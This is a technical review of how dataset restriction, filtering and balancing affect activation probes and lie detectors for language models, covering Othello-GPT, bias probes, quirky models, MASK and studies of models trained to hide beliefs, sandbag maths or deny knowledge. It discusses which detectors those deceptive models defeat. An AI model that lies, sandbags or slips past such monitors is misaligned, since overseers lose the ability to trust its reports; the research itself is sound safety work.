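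If a share q of the training statements is affirmative, the weights of the simple probe are proportional to g + (2q − 1)k. With the lengths in the table, the probe ranks negated statements correctly only if q is below about 72%. At 97%, it would still rank them backwards. This is only a partial explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were small neural networks, which can learn a separate rule for a minority of examples. Logistic regression also gives more weight to examples it gets wrong, so it may need fewer negated statements than a probe built from averages.

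The choice of method can matter even when the two kinds are equally common. Vicidomini also applied a method that finds the dominant direction among the differences between true and false statements, without using the truth labels. On pairs of both polarities, the result closely matched the flipping direction, with a cosine of 0.959. Averaging the signed differences cancels the flipping parts, but this method in effect squares them, so they add up. If the flipping direction is longer than the truth direction, the method will find the flipping direction instead.

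Marks and Tegmark found that training probes on statements and their opposites generally helped. Adding negated statements about cities improved accuracy mainly on other statements with "not". Adding statements that one number is smaller than another to statements that one number is larger also made the probes more accurate on Spanish–English translations, which look nothing like number comparisons.

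But a more accurate probe didn't always identify a direction with more influence on the model. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to LLaMA-2-13B's activations to make it label false translations as true. They scored each direction on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated false statements like true ones. The direction from a probe trained on the city statements scored 0.77, and adding the negated statements to the training data raised the score to 0.85. Training on the "larger than" statements gave a score of 0.71, but adding the "smaller than" statements lowered it to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark found this drop surprising and did not explain it.

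The severity of the problem also depends on the model. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in LLaMA-2-70B they separated in a common direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion on similar grounds. It tested whether probes trained on affirmative statements worked on negated statements of the same facts, in models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, and found that the more capable models had more consistent truth directions. A restricted dataset that is harmless for a large model could therefore be misleading for a small one.

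In his summary of the work, Bürger reports that a probe based on the two-direction account and trained on simple statements detected lies in 52 more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. He also says that the general direction might be a combination of other features, which could stop varying together in untested data. A reader suggested French text as one test.

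### A restriction that revealed the structure

In the truth example, mixing the two kinds of statement exposed the general direction. But in a model of the board game Othello, restricting the data revealed structure that mixing had hidden.

Othello-GPT is a small language model trained to continue lists of Othello moves with legal ones, without being given the board or the rules. *Emergent World Representations*, the 2022 paper that introduced it, tested whether its activations record whether each square is black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes could predict this accurately, but linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later reported accuracies of about 75% for the linear probes, about 98% for the nonlinear ones, and 62% for guessing the most common state of each square at each move.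 The model seemed to store the board in a form that no linear probe could use.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda trained separate linear probes on the odd and even moves. Each was nearly perfect on its own half and worked reasonably well on the other once he reversed its output. The model was representing whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, so "black" meant "mine" on black's turns and the opposite on white's. In the notation above, the colour of a disc has a flipping direction k but hardly any general direction g, so almost nothing remains when a probe averages over both players' turns.

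With the labels changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was over 99% accurate on all moves together. Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses this information. They changed the owner of a disc by adding a probe direction to the activations, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

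Restricting the data to one player's turns helped because the meaning of the label depended on whose turn it was. But a researcher who looked only at black's turns would have been misled, because a probe trained on those turns predicts black discs almost perfectly and seems to show that the model represents colour. Only the reversed predictions on white's turns show that the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

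### When most examples contain no signal

In the examples so far, restricting the data changed what the probe learned. Restriction can also change the score without changing the probe's target, if it selects the examples where the target is easiest to detect.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) studies probes for demographic attributes such as gender, race, religion and age. Tests of such probes usually use matched sentences like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", which all contain a marker of the attribute. Most sentences in ordinary text have no marker. Let α be the share of texts that have one. Hai and Li assume that the activations for a text without a marker carry no information about the label and lie on average halfway between the two groups.

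The best possible AUROC then follows from the three kinds of pair that a random positive and a random negative example can form:

AUROC(α) = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Here s is the distance between the centres of the two marked groups, measured relative to the spread within each group, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first term covers pairs in which both texts have a marker. The second covers pairs in which only one text has a marker, so the distance is half as large. The last covers pairs in which neither text has a marker, where the probe does no better than chance.

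For well-separated groups both values of Φ are close to 1. If every text has a marker, the AUROC is then about 1. At α = 0.3 it is

0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755

so the best score falls by about a quarter although the model represents the markers as clearly as before.

| Share of texts with a marker | Best AUROC, well-separated groups | Best AUROC, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.74 |
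| 30% | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Hai and Li tested this on six models and four attributes. With a marker in every text, all 24 combinations had an AUROC of 1.000, although the estimated s ranged from about 8 to 40. With a marker in 30% of texts, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.73, somewhat below the predicted maximum of 0.755, which they attribute to having only 300 texts. More complex probes didn't help much, as the theory predicts, because no classifier can find a label in a text that contains no information about it.

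The same limit would apply to a lie detector under the same assumptions. If the activations distinguished lies from honest answers in only 30% of cases, the best AUROC would be about 0.76, and restricting the data to those cases would raise it to 1. Both results would be correct, but only the first would measure the detector's performance on the whole population.

### No bias or too little data

A probe for bias might score close to 0.5 because the model doesn't represent the attribute, or because the test was too small to detect it. Hai and Li describe how to decide which conclusion the data can support.

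Suppose the test has 300 texts, half from each group. If the scores are unrelated to the labels, the AUROC is 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.033. For a researcher who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the true AUROC must be at least about 0.583. For well-separated groups, the formula above gives this value when about 9% of texts have a marker. If fewer do, the result will often look like guessing even though the model separates the marked texts perfectly.

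When the separation is small, the smallest detectable share is approximately

α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ) / (s √n)

where n is the number of test texts, δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm and γ is the accepted chance of missing a real effect. The two z values are the points below which a standard normal variable falls with probability 1 − δ and 1 − γ. For δ = 5% and γ = 20% they add up to about 2.49, so with 300 texts and s = 1 the threshold is about 0.3. The approximation breaks down for well-separated groups, where a larger s hardly helps because the unmarked texts are the limit.

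To apply the rule, the researcher counts the markers to find α and chooses the smallest separation that matters to them. If α is below the threshold for that separation, a score near 0.5 should count as "underpowered", not "unbiased". If α is above it, the same score is evidence against a separation of that size, though a smaller one may still exist. The calculation assumes a single held-out test set. Cross-validation makes the scores vary more, so Hai and Li multiply the standard deviation by 1.4, which roughly doubles the number of texts needed.

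The weakest assumption is that texts without a marker are uninformative. Hai and Li applied their gender probes, trained only on marked texts, to sentences about professions that didn't mention gender. The scores separated stereotypically male from stereotypically female occupations with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.87. This didn't harm their main experiments, because they gave the unmarked texts random labels. In natural text, where occupation and gender are correlated, a probe could score well above the formula's limit without explicit markers. Counting markers would then underestimate how much information the texts contain.

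### Probes that worked outside their training population

A probe trained on a restricted population doesn't always fail outside it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) report one of the more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In one task, a model prompted with "Bob" accepted a sum if its first digit was one too high. Eight base models and twelve datasets gave 96 quirky models.

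Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer is also the answer the model will give. The same is true of any dataset that keeps only the questions a model answers correctly. A probe could therefore learn either property, and the training data could not be used to tell which one it had learned. The researchers then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, using only questions on which Alice and Bob disagree.

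They expressed the result as the share of a gap:

(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained and tested on correct answers under Alice's name. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on all of Bob's hard ones, the best method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. So the probes mostly detected the correct answer even when the model was about to give a different one.

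Probes in the middle layers usually still tracked the correct answer on Bob's prompts, while some in later layers followed the model's output. Both kinds could score equally well on Alice's prompts, so Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where the probe's improvement over guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's. This criterion requires no untruthful examples, but it assumes that models compute the answer before determining what to output.

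### What decides whether a probe transfers

A probe built from class averages learns the difference d between them in its training population. If the averages differ by d′ in a new population, the probe ranks the classes correctly on average when d · d′ is positive. In the quirky models' middle layers, d and d′ were similar under both names. They pointed in partly opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements in Vicidomini's small model, and in almost exactly opposite directions for Othello-GPT's black and white turns. Even when d · d′ is positive, the probe may be a poor detector if d · d′ is small relative to the spread within the classes.

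The restricted data can be used to measure d but not d′, and more examples of the same kind, or a better score on them, won't change that. Even a few dozen labelled examples from the new population can expose a reversal as complete as the one Vicidomini found, although measuring a smaller loss takes many more. If no such examples exist, the researcher has to argue that the model computes the property in the same way in both populations. That assumption can easily be wrong, as the difference between middle and late layers in the quirky models shows.

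Training on a broader population makes it more likely that the probe learns something shared, but a single direction may then fit each part less well. Vicidomini's single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of well-known facts and 0.792 on a larger set of more obscure ones. On a mixture of that larger set and a third dataset, it fell to 0.638. A full linear probe scored 0.841 on the same mixture, which means that much of the information remained but no longer lay along one dominant direction. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that probes' predictions also depended on the statements placed before the one being tested, even when those statements were irrelevant.

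Later tests on lies have been less encouraging than the results on quirky models. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on models they had trained to hold hidden beliefs, and every detector that used activations did much worse there than on lies induced by a prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues tried eight published probes on role-playing models, and many of those also failed. The quirky models may have been an easier case. The main change between training and testing was a single name in the prompt. The fine-tuning was also light enough to leave the model's knowledge almost intact, since a probe trained on correct labels under Bob's name did nearly as well as one trained under Alice's. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of a small set of added ones, the best method closed 69% of the gap on hard questions, down from 76%.

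## Filtering by what the model knows, believes or answers

A false answer may be a mistake rather than a lie, so researchers usually filter a dataset of lies by what the model knows or believes. Filtering makes the labels more accurate, but it also changes the mix of examples and can make a cue such as pressure more predictive of lying.

A model's mistakes can easily look like lies. Some researchers had noticed that a probe often answers questions better than the model it reads, and concluded that the model represented the truth internally but output something else. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT2-XL and GPT-J with three sets of questions, counting a disagreement as "deception" only if the probe was confident and right while the model was confident and wrong. Only one of the three sets had many such cases. In most disagreements, the probe or the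 model was unsure. Both models are small and old, but with any model, a probe trained to separate true answers from false ones may learn to detect uncertainty.

### The usual filters

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses the simplest filter, which is whether the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. This removes most mistakes but lets through lucky guesses. A model that guesses on a yes/no question passes one check half the time, but passes five in a row only 1 time in 32. This is a good reason to sample several answers per question, and von Klinski and colleagues sampled five.

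Repeated checks also remove facts that the model usually gets right. If it answers a question correctly 90% of the time, it passes five checks in a row only 59% of the time. The remaining data lean towards the facts the model answers most reliably. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* suggests a stricter filter that also requires a minimum gap between the model's scores for the two answers.

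In MASK, Ren and colleagues filter by consistency. They ask the model about each fact three times without pressure and, for yes/no facts, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict or show no knowledge, they record "no belief" and never count the model's answer under pressure as a lie. False beliefs that the model holds consistently stay in the data, because MASK defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes.

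The UK AI Security Institute's *MASK* software lets users choose how strictly to filter. Under the "tolerant" setting, a belief must outnumber "no belief" in the answers to the direct questions. Under the "strict" setting, a single "no belief" anywhere disqualifies the example. Suppose a model never contradicts itself, but 10% of its answers are too vague to show a belief. Its examples would pass the tolerant filter 97% of the time and the strict one 59% of the time. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often in MASK, so a strict filter probably removes more of a weak model's answers. And since an answer without a belief can't count as a lie, a model can get a higher honesty score by being less consistent.

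Some researchers also ask another language model to judge each case, which can notice things that a comparison of answers misses. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a test in which the user claims to be making a bioweapon and demands a one-letter answer to a biology question. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that the error was deliberate. The whole reply is closer to a refusal, although the letter alone looks like a lie.

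All these filters can mislabel answers because they establish a model's belief in one conversation and use it to label an answer in another, where the belief may differ. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. They think the prompt changed what the model believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" is not a lie. Not every prompt changes the model's beliefs. On MASK, Gemini almost always dropped its assigned character when told that it could stop role-playing. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier answers had been true, its replies matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases.

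If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers can filter its false answers within a single conversation, keeping only those where the reasoning states the true belief. This should remove cases where the model's belief has changed, but it also removes every lie that the reasoning doesn't mention. Smith and colleagues point out that if all the remaining lies are spelled out, researchers can't tell whether a detector picks up deception in general or only deception put into words.

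| Filter | What it drops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer under a neutral prompt | Most mistakes, firmly held false beliefs | Lucky guesses, beliefs changed by the pressure prompt |
| Same answer across samples or related questions | Guesses, weakly held beliefs | Consistent confabulations, changed beliefs |
| Approval by a judge model | Borderline cases, such as random changes of answer | Cases the judge misreads |
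| Belief stated in the reasoning | Changed beliefs, unspoken lies | Reasoning that didn't produce the answer |

Misleading but true answers are missing from the table because datasets of lies usually start from false answers, so they never reach the filter.

### How a filter can create a correlation

Suppose a model knows half of 1,000 facts, and a researcher applies pressure on a random half of the questions, so knowledge and pressure are independent. The model answers correctly only if it knows the fact and is not under pressure.

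| | Neutral prompt | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the fact | 250 honest answers | 250 lies |
| Doesn't know the fact | 250 mistakes | 250 mistakes |

Across all 1,000 questions, pressure gives no information about what the model knows. But suppose the researcher wants to separate lies from mistakes and keeps only the 750 false answers. All of the lies came under pressure, compared with half of the mistakes. A probe that detects only pressure therefore ranks a lie above half of the mistakes and ties with the rest, so its AUROC is

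½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75

Among the false answers, pressure and knowledge share about 0.25 bits of information, although they shared none before filtering. Statisticians call this collider bias. Ignorance and pressure can each cause a false answer, so if the model answers falsely without pressure, it can't have known the fact.

Other selections from the same 1,000 answers give different results. The table shows how well two very simple probes separate lies from the other answers the researcher keeps.

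| Answers kept | AUROC, probe for pressure | AUROC, probe for knowing the fact |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| False answers only | 0.75 | 1 |
| Known facts only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answers under pressure only | 0.5 | 1 |

The standard filter keeps only facts the model knows. Here it makes pressure a perfect predictor of lying, because it removes the mistakes made under pressure, which were the only examples of pressure without lying. Keeping only answers given under pressure fixes this, but then a probe that detects whether the model knows the fact looks like a perfect lie detector, although it would also flag every honest answer under the neutral prompt. No selection removes both cues, because this model never gives an honest answer under pressure to a question it can answer. A real model sometimes does, and those answers are the most valuable in the dataset because neither cue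 distinguishes them from lies.

EleutherAI, a research group that took part in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, found a similar effect in real data. It asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, and kept 60 that the model always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. It then paired every question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer, which is false for the first 60 questions and true for the others. Three judge models, which saw only the conversations, still distinguished the two groups with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

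The judges were probably using their own knowledge. Whether one small judge could itself answer a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. When EleutherAI compared questions only with others that the judge could answer, or only with others that it couldn't, the remaining separation was indistinguishable from chance. The filter had made a question's difficulty a good guide to the label by keeping the extremes.

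A probe could use the same shortcut. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests probes on replies that all deny knowing the answer to a question. A denial counts as a lie only if the model had shown a belief about the answer in a neutral setting. Because every reply means the same thing, a probe can't rely on meaning, but it can still rely on how well known the fact is. Within this set, that is almost a legitimate way to detect lies, since a denial is a lie when the model knows the fact. It would fail on a mixture of honest answers and denials, where a well-known fact is no sign of lying.

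### Models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held beliefs contradicting their supposed lies. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the sentence automatically.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models, all based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. In one kind, the model assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. In another, it deliberately underperforms on maths questions in English. The models state the hidden belief in their reasoning but deny it in their replies. The researchers discarded any conversation in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

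The training data included such reasoning, so the models might only have been reciting it. Cooney and colleagues checked this with new tasks, such as translating a sentence into a language whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the trained gender in 78% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 did so in 60%. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

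They tested four detectors:

- The Apollo probe learns from factual statements that follow prompts asking for honesty or deception.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the model's yes/no answer to a follow-up question about whether it lied.
- The Unrelated Questions classifier uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 follow-up questions on other subjects.
- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and reply, without the system prompt.

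All four did better on more capable models when the lies were induced by a prompt. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between capability and performance ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. But the first three did much worse on the 13 trained models. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing would score 0.5.

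| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge still reached 0.82.

Most of this drop has explanations other than filtering, including the threshold and the kind of lie. The Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 but still ranked lies above honest answers about three times in four, which suggests that a threshold set on ordinary text no longer suited the fine-tuned models. The Apollo and Unrelated Questions detectors were also close to guessing when Cooney and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5 27B the instructions about the user's gender in a prompt, without fine-tuning it, so fine-tuning can't be the main reason these detectors failed on this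 kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that test, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop.

The judge's score depends on the filter, because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning, which the judge reads. They say that this favours the judge. The results on prompted lies also suggest that the judge relies on visible reasoning. It scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write out separate reasoning, and between 0.74 and 0.99 on the other models. The problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model has a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can include only lies that at least one method can detect.

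The Did-You-Lie probe's training data contain a smaller example of a filter that strengthens a cue. The training prompts tell the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Cooney and colleagues discard cases in which an honest model falsely confesses, so every remaining confession follows a lie. If half of the lies end in a confession, the word "yes" alone has an AUROC of 0.75, for the same reason as pressure in the earlier example. The probe has to learn something else only because some lies end in a denial.

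### Labels that changed on review

In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger study, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), with less encouraging results about labels. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including false statements of fact, deliberate underperformance and agreement with a user's mistaken opinion. They identified possible lies by comparing answers with and without pressure, as MASK does. GPT-5 then reviewed these cases with access to the correct answers, and its review changed about 25% of the labels.

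Many of the changes concerned sycophancy, where a model gives up its answer to agree with the user. An unsure model may switch answers whenever someone asks again, and if the user has just hinted at the other answer, a random switch looks like sycophancy. Counting switches away from the user's opinion as well would show how many happen by chance, but the original labels included only switches towards it.

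The judge, GPT-5, isn't fully reliable either. In a check on about ten examples per category, it agreed with a human annotator on every sycophancy case, 80% of the factual lies and 60% of the lies told in games. These samples are too small to rank the categories, but the disagreements show that the revised labels still contain errors.

Selecting answers that changed under pressure can also increase the share of questions with a wrong answer key. Cooney and colleagues checked a published set of lies about hazardous science. In this set, a lie is a wrong answer given under pressure to a question the model otherwise gets right. When a language model reviewed the examples, it disagreed with the marked answer in 13% of those labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. The reviewer makes errors too, but a probe trained on such data may partly learn to detect badly written questions.

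Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned whole Gemma 3 models, rather than training probes, to read a conversation and say whether it contained a lie. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data. On other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. The detectors seemed to transfer best between types of lie that were superficially similar. For instance, a detector trained on false denials of one kind of ability worked on deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

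They suggest that a model may not know why it gave an answer, that some of the lies may be reflexes, and that some prompts may have changed the model's beliefs. Any of these would mean the filters had let through cases that aren't lies. But weak transfer isn't evidence that the filters failed, because a detector could learn the surface features of each setting even from perfectly labelled lies. To test whether filtering is the problem, someone would have to train the same detector on differently filtered versions of the data and compare how well each transfers.

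### Statements the model can't judge

A filter that keeps only known facts leaves a probe with two classes, true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue for a third. In their account, a statement is true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it with a probability above some threshold, false if its negation has that much support, and neither otherwise. With a threshold of 0.8, a statement is neither if it has a probability of 0.6 and its negation has a probability of 0.4.

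If a dataset has no separate class for statements the model doesn't know, both keeping and removing those statements can cause problems. Without filtering, some labels may not match what the model represents. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is correctly labelled false, but a model that has never learned where Bissau is has no basis for representing it as false. Filtering improves the labels, but the probe is then never trained on unfamiliar statements. Nothing in its training pushes their scores towards the middle, so it may confidently classify them as true or false.

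A detector that is precise on filtered answers can be much less precise on unfiltered ones. Suppose 1,000 answers consist of 700 honest statements of known facts, 50 lies and 250 guesses, and a detector catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 5% of the honest statements. With the guesses removed from the test set, it flags 80 answers, of which 45 (56%) are lies. If the guesses are included and it flags half of them, it flags 205 answers, of which only 22% are lies.

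Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained probes with all three classes on 16 language models and report finding a third signal, distinct from those for true and false. Their probe can also decline to classify a statement when the evidence is weak. For a lie detector, their results suggest keeping some of the examples that the knowledge filter would discard and labelling them as a separate class.

### Deception by true statements

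Someone can also deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of Mr. Bronston, who was asked in court whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had also had accounts of his own.

Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that wasn't false. When he asked three small models to deceive without lying and gave them two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama 3.1 8B 67 times and Mistral 7B only 22 times. He then tested probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. The table shows the share of each kind of answer that the probes flagged as false.

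| Model | Training data | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Statements alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | Statements as replies | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral | Statements alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | Statements as replies | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma | Statements alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Statements as replies | 80% | 64% | 5% |

The probes trained and tested on statements alone flagged far fewer misleading answers than lies. Adding the question before each statement, in both training and testing, narrowed the gap for Llama and Gemma and reversed it for Mistral. Berger suggests that including the question helps the probe detect deceptiveness as well as falsehood.

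A simpler explanation may be that the probes were responding to unusual content or wording. For example, one misleading answer to a question about what hippos eat is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. This isn't misleading without the question, yet the probes flagged about half of such answers when they were shown without their questions, at least twice as many as the honest ones. With the question, the answer is also off the subject, which a probe might detect without representing any intention to mislead. Testing the probes on true answers that are irrelevant but harmless would help to distinguish these explanations.

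How much this gap matters depends on how people use the detector. Smith and colleagues argue that a detector of known falsehoods could still expose strategic deception if an investigator asks follow-up questions and runs the detector on the answers. If Bronston had been asked directly about his personal accounts, he would have had to admit the truth, lie or refuse to answer. But a monitor that only reads a conversation as it happens can't ask follow-up questions, so its training data would need to include true but misleading statements as well as lies.

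## Balancing the dataset without adding a new bias

Filtering usually leaves cells of very different sizes, so the cue still predicts the target. The 1,000 answers in the pressure example include 400 lies under pressure but only 50 under the neutral prompt. Some ways of evening out the cells discard much more data than others. Balancing can also distort the results, either through the choice of which examples to drop or because splitting the data into training and test sets can make the cells uneven again.

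### Five ways to balance 1,000 answers

Subsampling cuts every cell to the size of the smallest. The smallest cell here is the 50 lies under the neutral prompt, so the researcher keeps those and a random 50 from each of the other three cells, for a total of 200 answers. This works with any kind of probe, but it discards 800 answers, including half of the 100 honest answers under pressure, which were already scarce.

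Reweighting keeps every answer and changes how much each one counts in training. To give each cell a quarter of the total weight, an answer in a cell of size n gets a weight of 250/n:

| Cell | Answers | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, honest | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Neutral, lie | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Pressure, honest | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Pressure, lie | 400 | 0.625 | 250 |

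These 1,000 answers are worth less than 1,000 answers from equal cells, because a quarter of the weight rests on only 50 of them. The effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of answer i. The weights add up to 1,000, so the numerator is 1,000,000. The squared weights add up to about 139 + 1,250 + 625 + 156 = 2,170, which gives an effective sample size of about 461.

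If a probe is built from the difference between class averages and the activations vary equally within every cell, the random error in the probe's weights is the same as with 461 answers spread evenly over the four cells. That error is about a third smaller than with the 200 subsampled answers. But there are still only 50 neutral lies, and if they are unrepresentative, a weight of 5 makes the problem worse.

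Oversampling repeats examples from the smaller cells until they match the largest, so each neutral lie would appear nine times. On average this has the same effect as reweighting. The main danger is that copies of one answer end up in both the training and the test set, so the probe can score well by memorising answers. Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022), in *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, avoided this by oversampling only the training data. They wanted to predict alcohol misuse from brain scans without relying on sex or recruitment site. Both subsampling and oversampling stopped sex and site from predicting misuse, but after subsampling the scans no longer predicted it significantly either. Rane and colleagues think this is probably because subsampling removed 100 to 250 training examples.

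Matching pairs each lie with an honest answer that shares the cue. There are enough answers for 50 pairs under the neutral prompt and 100 under pressure, so matching keeps 300 answers. This is more than subsampling keeps, because lies only have to be equally common under both prompts and the four cells can differ in size. A researcher can also match on the question, which controls for topic and difficulty but discards any question on which the model always lies or never does.

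The last option is to add examples to the rare cells, which is much easier with a language model than with brain scans. At the rates in the table, another 3,500 neutral answers would yield about 350 more lies, and another 1,500 answers under pressure would yield about 300 more honest ones. Every cell would then hold at least 400 answers, although more answers to the same questions would add less information than answers to new ones.

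Writing the missing examples by hand is quicker, but if they all go into one cell, the probe can learn to detect who wrote them. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes VQA2.0, a dataset of questions about images that spreads its additions more evenly. For every question, its makers added a second image with a different answer, which makes the answer much harder to predict from the question alone.

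### When the weights stop mattering

Unlike subsampling, reweighting uses all the data, but it has almost no effect on some probes. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced neural networks early in training, but that this influence faded once the network could separate the training examples perfectly.

The reason is easiest to see for logistic regression. If some boundary puts every training example on the correct side, the probe can keep reducing its training error by making all its scores more extreme. Eventually the error on every example is so close to zero that giving an example five times the weight adds almost nothing to the total. The examples nearest the boundary then determine where it lies, whatever their weights.

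Probes often have more activations than training examples, and a linear boundary can then almost always separate the training set. When it does, weighting the examples tends to lose its effect. L2 regularisation, which penalises large probe weights, restores some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton point out that the researcher then has to tune the penalty to get the intended weighting, with no obvious rule for its strength. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that example weights also matter again under a different loss function, which falls more slowly as an example moves away from the boundary. A probe built from class averages doesn't have this problem, because the example weights enter the averages directly.

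Even when the data aren't separable, the obvious weights may be too small. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed a linear classifier for two classes of unequal size, assuming normally distributed features and squared-error loss. Let π be the share of the rarer class and r the number of features per training example. The usual weight for the rarer class is (1 − π)/π, but the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

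(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · r/(2π − r)

Consider a dataset in which the rarer class makes up a fraction π = 0.2 of the examples and the ratio of features to examples is r = 0.2. The usual weight is 4, but the weight that makes the two error rates equal is 7. Such a weight exists only if r is below 2π, which is 0.4 here.

Their results also show how much subsampling can raise the error rate. In the same example, with the class centres four standard deviations apart, the error rate is about 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% with subsampling. Both error rates depend on the number of features divided by the effective sample size, which is 64% of the original sample with the usual weights and 40% after subsampling.

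Reweighting is better when the rare cells are small and the probe is well regularised or built from averages. Subsampling is safer when the probe can separate the training set, or when the smallest cell is large enough that losing data hardly matters. A compromise is to draw many balanced subsamples, train a probe on each and average the results. *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences* describes 100 such training sets drawn from one set of brain recordings. For a probe built from class averages, averaging over enough subsamples gives the same result as reweighting.

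### A score that rises after balancing

Balancing a dataset can raise a probe's score, even though removing a helpful cue should normally lower it. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2019) trained classifiers to predict gender from 217 brain scans, to test whether the scans revealed anything beyond brain size. Brain size alone gave a score of about 0.8, where guessing would give 0.5. They dropped scans until brain size was no longer significantly correlated with gender, which left 117 scans for the grey matter analysis and 131 for the white matter analysis. Many of the classifiers then scored higher than before.

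To find out why, Snoek and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 examples and a single feature, and examined the one in which balancing raised the score most, from 0.589 to 0.801. In that dataset, the classifier got 75% of the dropped examples wrong, compared with 20% of those that remained. In the real data, the dropped scans were also harder to classify than the rest.

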